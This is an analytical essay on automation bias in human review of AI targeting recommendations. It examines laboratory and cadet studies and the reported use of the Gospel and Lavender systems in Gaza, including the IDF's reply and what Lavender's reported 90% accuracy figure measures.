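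Copying the software's errors would be a particular problem in targeting. Suppose software always misidentifies people who deliver bread to a base as fighters. An analyst who has worked with it for months might make the same mistake unaided. If commanders then asked that analyst to check a sample of the software's names by hand, the analyst would wrongly confirm the bread deliverers as fighters, and the software would look more accurate than it was.

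### When people ignore the machine

The largest recent analysis, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. On these tasks, rejecting good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. People kept a correct first answer in 80% of cases when wrong advice contradicted it, but accepted correct advice in only 34% of cases when their first answer was wrong.

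Holbrook's participants also answered before they heard the advice, yet they changed their answers about two-thirds of the time when the robot disagreed. The difference may come from how sure people were. Holbrook and colleagues adjusted their task to make participants uncertain, and the symbol had vanished by the time the robot disagreed. Students who kept their answers started with an average confidence of about 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who switched. Someone judging a skin lesion or a video probably has more information than someone remembering a symbol seen for half a second.

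If this is right, a target reviewer with strong evidence of their own, such as a week of surveillance footage, would often trust it over a conflicting machine recommendation. A reviewer with only three minutes and a machine translation would be more likely to defer to the machine, as Holbrook's students did.

### How far the results carry over to target review

Participants' decisions in these studies could not kill anyone, and it is hard to say whether real stakes would increase or reduce over-reliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that people with no stake in a task put in less effort, so laboratory studies may exaggerate over-reliance. But a reviewer in wartime also fears letting an attacker go. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI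 finding they doubted, because of the legal risk. If an army blames officers more for missing a fighter than for killing a civilian, the same kind of fear would lead them to approve doubtful names.

Another difference is the share of wrong advice, which ranged from 17% to 50% in the four main studies. If targeting software is wrong much less often, reviewers may check even less, as Parasuraman's participants did when the aid was perfect. But if real targets are rare, most of the names on a list can be wrong, as in the invented town of 10,000 men, where 495 of the 585 flagged men were civilians.

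Purely as an illustration, if reviewers in that town did as well as Dratsch's most experienced radiologists, they would keep 82.3% of the real fighters and reject 45.5% of the civilians. The list would shrink to about 344 names, about 270 of them civilians. Precision would rise from 15% to only about 22%, and 16 real fighters would drop off the list.

Holbrook's experiments most closely resemble target review in their lack of feedback. The researchers never told participants whether they had been right, in order to imitate decisions in which the ground truth is unknown. Feedback in real target review could be worse than none where a military presumes that the people it kills were combatants, a practice that Holbrook and colleagues mention.

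All four studies tested people working alone, while several people usually handle a nomination. Skitka's two-person crews did no better than individuals, but the crew members worked side by side with the same aid. Berger and colleagues examined an arrangement in which a person and the machine judge each case separately, and a second person, who has not seen the machine's answer, decides when they disagree. By their calculations, this was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

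That gain came mostly from accepting more of the machine's correct answers. When the machine was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, the tiebreaker rejected the machine's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice in the usual way. With an arrangement like this, reviewers could be more accurate overall and still approve more wrongful strikes. They could avoid that by treating any disagreement as a reason not to strike, but they would miss more real targets.

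These experiments make it hard to believe that human sign-off alone removes most of a machine's errors. They can't provide an error rate for target review, because the harm from wrong advice varied so much with the task and the evidence people had. A closer test would have one group of working analysts judge old target files with the software's score and a second group judge them without it. Investigators would already have established the facts behind each file, and a small, known share of the nominations would be wrong. Kahn and colleagues, who think that researchers have not tested automation bias enough with military decision-support systems, compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public.

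## An aircraft identification test on the public and on West Point cadets

In the test behind that comparison, people identify aircraft as friendly or enemy with help from an adviser that is wrong half the time. Horowitz and Kahn ran it in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave it to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, who will become Army officers when they graduate.

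### How the test worked

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's by looking at the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They began with five practice rounds with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. They then completed five easier rounds and five harder ones, with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In the harder rounds, the picture completely hid one of the three features.

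After each participant gave a first answer, a "team member" made a recommendation, and the participant could keep the answer or switch. The researchers described the team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They randomly varied both descriptions and whether the advice was right, which made eight versions. In a ninth version, the control, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. The description of the team member's testing was unrelated to how often the advice was right.

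### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to be impressed without seeing its limits. They scored each person's AI background from quiz questions, familiarity with the subject and experience such as programming. The results, published in 2024, fitted the prediction. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching answers was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with more and 16% for those with the most.

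Horowitz and Kahn call the peak in switching "automation bias", but they counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who corrected a mistake counted the same as someone who abandoned a right answer. Switching can also be sensible. People who got every practice round wrong had good reason to want help, and they switched on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

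An appendix to the study reports a measure that comes closer to good judgement, the share of switches that were improvements. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. That supports the idea that knowledge of AI helps, but few people had much of it. Only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly, so the fall at the top of the curve is based on a small group.

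### Why the study has two pairs of error rates

For a fairer comparison with the cadets, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with an AI adviser, since nobody could fully check the advice in the harder ones. That is reasonable, but it leaves out the rounds most like the situation of Christo's analyst, who could not check the translation.

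The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of all trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Those trials include ones with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. The paper also gives rates of 18.2% and 8.3% from a regression, a statistical model that here adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. These rates are about twice as high mainly because the regression uses only trials with wrong advice.

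The paper's counts support this. Four of the nine versions had an AI adviser, so 702 people doing five easier rounds each should produce about 1,560 trials with AI advice, close to the paper's 1,592. The advice was wrong at random half the time, so about 796 of the 1,592 trials should have had wrong advice. The public made 143 errors, which is 9% of 1,592 and 18% of 796.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
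|---|---:|---:|
| All trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice | about 18% | about 8% |
| Counted as "algorithm aversion" | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| As a share of trials with correct advice | about 90% | about 89% |

The higher pair is the right measure of how often people accept a machine's mistakes, because the 9.0% and 3.9% also depend on how often the researchers made the AI right. If they had made it right more often, both figures would have been lower even if people had handled its mistakes no better.

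### The problem with the aversion figure

The counts do not support two conclusions that Kahn and colleagues draw about algorithm aversion, which they define as rejecting correct advice. The first is that both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The second is that the cadets were no less averse than the public.

A person can reject correct advice only if their own first answer was wrong. The paper counts 718 cases of aversion among the public, out of about 796 trials with correct advice. For all of these to be real rejections, the public's first answers would have to be wrong at least 90% of the time, but random guessing would be wrong only 50% of the time. The cadets' 229 cases out of about 258 are even less plausible, because cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right.

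The researchers almost certainly counted every trial in which the advice was correct and the person did not switch, including trials in which the person was right from the start and the AI agreed. By this measure, someone who identified every aircraft correctly and never switched would be counted as averse in every trial with correct advice, or about 50% of all trials. The reported 45% is close to that maximum and provides almost no evidence of distrust. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer, but counting agreement as rejection is a more serious problem.

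We can make a rough correction by assuming that people's first answers were as accurate as their practice answers, which were 52% right for the public and 77% for the cadets. On that assumption, when the AI wrongly contradicted a right answer, the public switched to the wrong one about 35% of the time and the cadets about 10%. When the AI correctly contradicted a wrong answer, the public accepted the AI's answer about 20% of the time and the cadets about 49%.

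The cadets would then be better at both, and less averse than the public, as Kahn and colleagues predicted before seeing the data. But the practice rounds had clearer pictures and no time limit, so first answers in the real rounds may have been less accurate than in practice. If the cadets' accuracy dropped much more than the public's, most of their apparent advantage in accepting corrections would disappear.

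### Does military education explain the difference?

Cadets are probably less likely than the public to follow wrong advice. Although the cadets made only 20 such errors, the regression's 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point teaches every cadet about AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine".

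Defense One (2026) reported that these efforts "seemed to work." It described the error as trusting a mistaken chatbot, although participants read a short verdict on a picture of an aircraft and did not talk to a chatbot.

AI education in particular is a weak explanation. Cadets scored higher on AI background, but in the regression, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Cadets also doubted more than the public that AI is more accurate than humans. If that doubt had protected them, they should have followed the human analyst more readily than the AI, but they switched about equally often for both.

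They did respond to the description of testing, switching nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible if the description is honest, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was no more accurate. A military could probably get officers like these to rely more on a poor targeting system by describing it as thoroughly tested.

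A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, even with clear pictures, feedback and unlimited time. Many members of the public may not have understood the task or tried hard, and someone who cannot identify the aircraft has little reason to resist advice. The difference between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, and effort even more roughly.

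Apart from military training, the groups also differed in when they were tested. The public took the test in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and because most people still know little about AI. The first reason is fair, but the second is harder to accept because their own earlier study found that small differences in AI background change how much people rely on it. They also concede that some of the cadets' higher scores come from greater exposure to AI tools since 2022.

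The cadets were all American students at a selective academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries. The director of a compulsory course invited 529 cadets by email to take the survey, offering bonus points worth 0.1% of the course, and the 236 who completed it may have been more conscientious than the rest. Comparing new cadets with graduating ones, or West Point with a civilian American university in the same year, would be a much better test of whether the training works.

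Even if it does work, the result would be hard to apply to target lists. As in Holbrook's experiments, the stakes were low and participants answered before they saw the advice. Kahn and colleagues doubt early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to review targets proposed by software. But even an officer with plenty of time may not have a reliable guide to check a name against, like the one participants had for the aircraft.

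Kahn and colleagues point out that the test also did not measure omission errors. In the control rounds, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the researchers could not see whether participants had come to depend on being prompted. The results don't show whether a cadet would notice a clinic missing from a database.

### Other studies of soldiers

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an Australian experiment that included a visual check and a more realistic decision. In it, 81 officer cadets each watched 12 video clips while playing gunners protecting a patrol. They could fire by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, while others had labels like those of object-recognition software that could be right or wrong.

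Neither correct nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. In one set of clips, cadets were much more likely to make the wrong decision when the person carried a camera rather than a rifle, and correct labels did not measurably reduce their mistakes. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. The researchers had also warned the cadets that labels might be wrong, and the cadets could see the person for themselves. The result fits the earlier evidence that people can resist wrong advice when they have good information of their own.

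A much larger study imitated target review more closely. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reproduced by the security expert Schneier in *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

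This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's, but weaker evidence that they would catch the machine's mistakes. For example, if officers approved 70% of strikes proposed by people and 60% of those proposed by software, they would be warier of the software but might still approve most of its wrong targets. More detailed information removed the difference between the two sources. That is an improvement if the details help officers judge the target, but details produced by the same software could make a bad recommendation more convincing.

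Other research measures how much officers trust AI, but not what they do with its advice. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed nearly 100 senior officers about imaginary AI systems in a war against a major power. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust fell to 0.47 for systems that put the most civilians at risk.

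In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko describes giving the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at universities across the United States. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, particularly if those systems contributed a lot to the mission. This contrasts with the caution of the West Point cadets, although the two groups had different training and answered different questions.

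Officers' stated trust may also be a poor guide to what they do. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss another survey of cadets and senior officers. Lushenko says that military culture has taught senior officers to support technology they do not trust, and that training can lead cadets to trust even arrangements in which AI directs human soldiers. Military education can therefore reduce reliance on machines or increase it, as the Army's training of its Patriot crews did before the Tornado was shot down.

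## The Gospel and Lavender: reported review of targets in Gaza

The most detailed public accounts of people approving targets proposed by software come from Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. They cover two systems, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes places to bomb, and Lavender, which picks out people. Almost all public information about how officers reviewed these targets comes from anonymous members of the Israeli military, and the military disputes much of it.

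+972 Magazine published *‘A mass assassination factory’* in November 2023 with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The article drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, including people from military intelligence and the air force. For +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reported the testimony of the same six, so it adds little independent confirmation. It also attributes some remarks to "one intelligence officer" and others to "another Lavender user", although +972 attributes them all to one man, a senior officer it calls B.

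Two American newspapers interviewed more people. A December 2024 Washington Post report drew on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Most of these people are anonymous, so some may have spoken to more than one outlet.

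### What the systems produce

The Israeli military says the Gospel helps it identify enemy combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The people who spoke to +972 Magazine mostly described recommendations to bomb buildings, including the homes of suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

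According to The Washington Post, the Gospel combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that scan intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks. One searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst then vets each recommendation. If it passes, a senior officer adds it to the "target bank", a store of targets ready to be attacked.

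Lavender's output is harder to check than the photograph, where an analyst can see whether the software has found the fabric. The officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Its developers gave it data on known members, from which it learned their shared characteristics. It then looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people.

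A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, gives examples of characteristics that such a system could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Three people told The Washington Post that factors like these raised a person's Lavender score, as did being named in Hamas files. Some of these factors become weaker evidence in a war, because people who have fled their homes have new addresses and may well have new phones.

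The choice of training examples may have caused further mistakes. A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, applying it to civil defence workers and to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Software trained on these examples could learn to treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of a fighter, and then give high scores to other civilians with similar patterns. This is one person's account, though, and The Guardian notes that the published testimony does not specify the kinds of data the developers used.

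Someone has to set a threshold before scores can be used to select targets. In a 2023 lecture, "Colonel Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. B. told +972 Magazine that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. He said that Lavender generated 37,000 potential targets at its peak, but that the number changed all the time with the definition of a Hamas operative. Four of the six officers gave the 37,000 figure.

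The Guardian puts pre-war estimates of Hamas's armed wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. The list also covered Islamic Jihad, so the difference between its length and those estimates is not a count of mistakes. But lowering a threshold adds people who look less like the known members, so precision normally falls as sensitivity rises. B. said that with a broader definition, the software started flagging police officers and civil defence staff. A reviewer who had learned to trust names above the old threshold would have had less reason to trust the new ones, as would a reviewer moving between the two invented towns with different numbers of fighters.

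### What reviewers checked

In earlier wars, before listing a person as a target, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the person was a senior militant, find out where he lived and establish when he was at home. The Washington Post reports that analysts needed at least two independent sources, and that a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target.

About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine's sources, the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists, after staff checked a sample by hand and put the lists' accuracy at 90%. From then on, officers did not have to find out why the software had chosen a name or look at the raw intelligence. Some claims about what officers did instead come from far more people than others.

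| Reported claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name | B., in +972 Magazine |
| The only required check on a junior suspect was that he was male | An unstated number of the six officers in +972 Magazine; one person in The Washington Post, who said this applied at certain times |
| The human-derived intelligence needed to support a Lavender prediction fell from two pieces to one | Two people in The Washington Post |
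| Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating Lavender at all | One soldier in The Washington Post |
| In some units, a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm a militant | Three officers in Kingsley |
| The amount of checking varied between units | At least eight officers in Kingsley |

B. gave the 20-second figure for the time he spent making sure that a suspect was a man, which he could do by listening to a voice. An estimate of civilian casualties came afterwards. The London Review of Books applied the figure more broadly in September 2024, when it wrote that commanders had as little as 20 seconds to sign off bombings. The Washington Post reported that vetting recommendations from the two systems took between three minutes and five hours, so B.'s check may not have been typical.

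The check was also very weak. The reasoning was that the armed groups have no women, so a woman's name had to be a mistake. The check could therefore catch wrong names only when they belonged to women. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from a suspect giving his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check would miss all of these. In the invented town, where everyone on the list was a man, it would have removed none of the 495 civilians.

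Some officers in other units told Kingsley's team that they confirmed a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. That is much better evidence than a score, provided that the listener understands the conversation. Some units had Arabic-speaking soldiers listen to the calls, while others used automatic translation. Two former senior officers told The Washington Post that an internal audit had found that some of the military's Arabic-language tools misinterpreted important slang. For example, Hamas members used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish this from references to the fruit.

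Soldiers also used facial recognition to compare photographs of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. A source told The Washington Post that the matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that the people were still active members. Even when a match correctly identifies someone in the database, it is no evidence that he belongs there.

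The later estimate of civilian casualties often depended on software too. According to 17 soldiers and officials who spoke to Kingsley's team, the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. Officers then assumed that people had left a building at the same rate as the rest of its sector. If the model estimated that a quarter of a sector's residents remained, officers would assume that a building that once housed 40 people now held ten.

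This method of estimating occupancy misses people whose phones have no power and families who have crowded into one building for shelter. One soldier told The Washington Post that his unit's program showed a green light when it estimated occupancy at 25% or less, which was enough to pass the building to a commander for a decision. If a commander took the green light to mean that no closer check was needed, people could die from an omission error even if the software had named the right man.

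Former officials told The Washington Post that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but one former official doubted that even the people preparing the reports always knew the difference. A commander who wanted to check the software's recommendations more carefully would not have known from the reports which ones they were.

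### The demand for targets

Israel started automating the search for targets partly because its air force kept running out of them. RUSI, a British defence think tank, writes that the military set up a targeting directorate in 2019 to build a bank of targets before any war, because in earlier conflicts the air force had hit every target it knew about within a few weeks. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out after three weeks of the 2014 war and ten days of fighting in 2021, hitting 100 to 200 targets a day.

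Aviv Kochavi, the military's chief of staff until early 2023, said in an interview quoted by +972 Magazine that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 2021 fighting, he said, "the machine" produced 100 a day. Taken literally, these figures mean that target production became about 730 times as fast.

The comparison is unreliable, however. Israel struck at least 5,266 targets in Gaza in 2014, which would have taken more than a century to prepare at 50 a year, so Kochavi was presumably counting a narrower kind of target or describing an unusually slow period. He was also comparing a quiet year with a war, when intelligence staff work much harder. The army does not necessarily attack every target the software generates, either. At 100 a day, the software would have generated about 1,100 targets in the 11 days of fighting, but a Unit 8200 commander said in a lecture that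 data science had helped the army hit 450, according to The Washington Post.

The pace after October 2023 was clearly higher, even without Kochavi's figures. The military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley's team that the air force used up much of its target bank within days. Five officers said many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of new targets each day.

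Staff described pressure to produce more targets. A member of the targeting directorate told +972 Magazine that there was no time to look deeply into a target and that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". B. said his superiors shouted at officers to bring them more targets. Another officer told the magazine that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people on his own initiative to a system that tracks suspects and sends an alert when they go home. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to make.

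Interviews in the London Review of Books suggest that the pressure reached units that had never worked on targeting. A reservist, David, said that his unit had only watched people in Gaza until the war began, when it started listing them as targets, though many had no part in Hamas's military operations. His commander felt a need to show success so that military leaders would keep supporting the unit, and standards fell.

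Well before the war, some commanders saw careful human work as an obstacle. In his book, Sariel complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Arab News' *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* quotes his vision of 80,000 targets prepared before a war and 1,500 new ones every day during it. Sariel wrote that people would still decide whether to attack, but 1,500 targets a day would require either a great many people or very quick decisions.

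Looser rules allowed officers to use this supply of targets. Kingsley reported in The New York Times that at 1 p.m. on 7 October, military leaders authorised mid-ranking officers to attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars, officers often had to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians, and they were rarely allowed to risk killing as many as ten. Two of the officers interviewed by +972 Magazine had already described a limit of 15 or 20 civilians for junior suspects. The New York Times had firmer evidence because its reporters verified the orders with officers who knew their contents.

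A second order, on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials described it as a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the paper that officers might have read it as a quota. Military leaders removed the limit two days later.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the main claims. In a statement that the Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they say that they do not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one. They call Lavender "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources to keep information on members of armed groups up to date, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. According to the statement,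 analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions.

The statement also says that commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually, using the information they have beforehand, and do not attack if the harm would be excessive. The IDF say that international law allows attacks on members of an organised armed group, and that Hamas hides its fighters and weapons among civilians. They add that most of their munitions are precision-guided, that trained pilots use onboard systems to aim the unguided ones, and that they investigate exceptional incidents. They reject outright the claim that they had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

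According to Space War, a military spokesman said that every target needs approval from both an intelligence officer and a field commander. The IDF (2024) later published a longer explanation on their website, last updated on 19 October 2026, which describes the Gospel as a tool that suggests physical objects for analysts to research further. The IDF say that analysts may not rely solely on a suggestion from the Gospel or on a person's presence in Lavender, and that the officers who identify targets do not decide whether to attack them. They also say that both tools make analysis more precise and reduce the risk of error.

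Part of this reply is hard to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's lecture. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said it had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. The IDF may mean the software only ranks people and an analyst formally identifies them, but ranking people by their likeness to known militants is prediction in the ordinary sense of the word. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also notes that the IDF do not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

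The description of Lavender as a database has better support. Sixteen soldiers and officials told Kingsley's team about databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, one of them code-named Lavender. Six officers said the databases sometimes contained outdated information. A database can still work as a kill list if a unit treats everyone in it as a confirmed militant, as three officers said some units did. The military told the newspaper that this was not its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

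Both accounts could be partly true, since the IDF mostly describes what its rules require and the officers describe what people did. The IDF could settle much of this by publishing how long examinations took and how often analysts rejected a name, but its explanation, updated in 2026, still gives neither figure. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. AI Incident Database's *Incident 672*, which collects reports on both systems up to 2025, describes their accuracy and the degree of human control as still disputed.

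The review may also not be fully independent of the software. According to the IDF, an analyst checks a suggestion from the Gospel against the sources behind it, and against additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst who follows this rule may look only at the material the software used. That would catch a misread photograph, but probably not a phone registered to the wrong person. The Patriot crew's transponder check had the same weakness.

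### Reviewers' bias or commanders' rules

Even if the officers' accounts are broadly accurate, automation bias may not be the main cause of the deaths they describe. In a second +972 Magazine article from April 2024, several experts argued that people's decisions explain the destruction better than the software does. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said the technology was a problem, but people decided how the army used it. The technology writer Brian Merchant thought AI gave militaries a rationale for violence they already wanted to commit.

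The best evidence for this view is that officers knew the software made mistakes and had permission to accept them. One told +972 Magazine that the protocol was to go ahead even without knowing that the machine was right about a particular person, because "statistically it's fine". Another thought verifying a senior commander was worth an officer's time, but verifying a junior suspect was not. Someone who trusted the software too much would have little reason to treat the two differently, so this officer seems to have been deciding which targets were important enough to check.

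The order of 7 October supports the same conclusion. It made tens of thousands of junior fighters into targets and accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for each strike, and neither decision depended on trust in Lavender. A perfectly accurate list would still have led to the bombing of family homes. Commanders who could not see which recommendations came from software can also hardly have approved them because they trusted a machine. The Israeli personnel tested for *Black Box Warfare* were, if anything, warier of software than of people.

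But B.'s account also describes something close to automation bias. He said that officers made checks at first, saw that the system was usually right, and eventually came to rely on it, much as Parasuraman's participants did. He also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His worry about grieving soldiers is fair, but it is a better reason to assign calmer reviewers than to remove human review.

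Reviewers also had little chance to learn that their trust was misplaced. Eleven officers told Kingsley's team that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike afterwards. Automation bias may also have shaped the policy itself, since the commanders who approved the automatic use of Lavender applied the result from one sample to a list whose threshold kept changing.

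The people giving these accounts have reasons to prefer one explanation over another. An officer who calls himself a stamp of approval shares the blame with the software and whoever wrote the protocol. When the military says that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone, it blames individuals who broke the rules. Records made at the time would be more reliable than either account.

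Knowing when checks became shorter would be especially useful for working out why they did. Officers were probably deferring to the software if the change came before the army approved Lavender's lists, but the approval is the likelier cause if it came afterwards. The testimony on this is confusing. +972 Magazine's sources put the approval about two weeks into the war, but one of them, E., said that the mass bombing of junior suspects happened only in the first week or two. If E. is right, many of these strikes took place while officers were still supposed to be checking names properly.

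It would also help to know how much spare time reviewers had. B. said he checked dozens of names a day and spent 20 seconds on each. At that rate, even 60 names would have taken 20 minutes. He no doubt had other work, but the number of names alone did not require such short checks. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the military's "target factory" around the clock. If all of them had reviewed names, they could have spent an hour on each of Lavender's 37,000 in about ten 12-hour shifts each.

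In practice, reviewing the names would have taken longer, because not all 300 were analysts and they also had to review the Gospel's targets. Still, it seems they could have reviewed each name properly within weeks, so the speed was largely the commanders' choice. A senior officer told Kingsley's team that Israel's leaders believed the country's existence was at stake and feared a second invasion from Lebanon. That explains some of the urgency in the first days, but much less of the urgency about junior suspects who were asleep at home.

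Investigators could also check which files reviewers opened, if the software kept a record. An analyst who approved a name after finding that the raw intelligence contradicted the score was deferring to the machine, while one who never opened the file because the protocol did not require it was following a policy. Investigators could also compare how quickly officers approved names from Lavender and names from human informants. If they approved both equally fast, the cause was haste or the rules, and removing the software would not have made them more careful.

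Differences between units could also help show whether policy or trust in the software led reviewers to accept names. Under the same general directives, some officers insisted on hearing a suspect talk about his role, while others accepted a listing. If the less careful units had stricter quotas or explicit permission from their own commanders to check less, local policy would explain the difference. If they had the same orders and workload, trust in the software becomes a more likely explanation. The military also tightened some of its rules from November 2023, and halved the number of civilians officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat. If commanders also asked for more checking then, the records should show whether reviewers resumed it or kept approving names as before.

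## What the published error figures measure

The officer who called it "statistically fine" to attack someone on the list without checking the name was relying on Lavender's reported accuracy of 90%. This is probably the best-known error figure for any targeting software, and people have understood it in quite different ways. It can't be compared with the best-known figure for the American Maven system, about 60%, because the two measure different things.

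### Where Lavender's 90% came from

The figure comes from a sample that intelligence staff checked by hand before the army approved Lavender's lists. According to +972 Magazine's sources, it was a random sample of several hundred people the software had selected. Ynetnews reports that the intelligence unit judged the results, so the organisation that used the software also assessed it. The only evidence for the figure is the officers' testimony, which Fortune could not verify, as Meyer (2024) noted in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*.

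A random sample of several hundred names is enough to estimate an error rate roughly. Suppose the staff checked 300 names and found 30 wrong. The standard error, which measures how much such an estimate varies by chance, is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 300), or about 1.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 10%, or roughly 6.6% to 13.4%. In a list of 37,000 people, that is about 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names. If the staff checked 900 names and found the same 10% error rate, the interval would narrow to about 8% to 12%, or roughly 3,000 to 4,400 people.

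These ranges allow only for chance. The definition of a correct name could matter more, and +972 Magazine gives two. It says the staff who checked the sample judged each person's "affiliation with Hamas", but later in the same article it describes the 10% as people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing at all. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer or civil defence worker could count as correct under the first definition and wrong under the second. One source asked whether "operative" covered someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or someone who had left.

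Suppose 270 of the 300 people were affiliated with Hamas in some way, but 30 of those 270 worked for the police or civil defence. The software would be 90% right about affiliation but only 80% right about fighters. At 80%, a list of 37,000 names would include 7,400 people who were not fighters, far more than the top of the range for sampling error.

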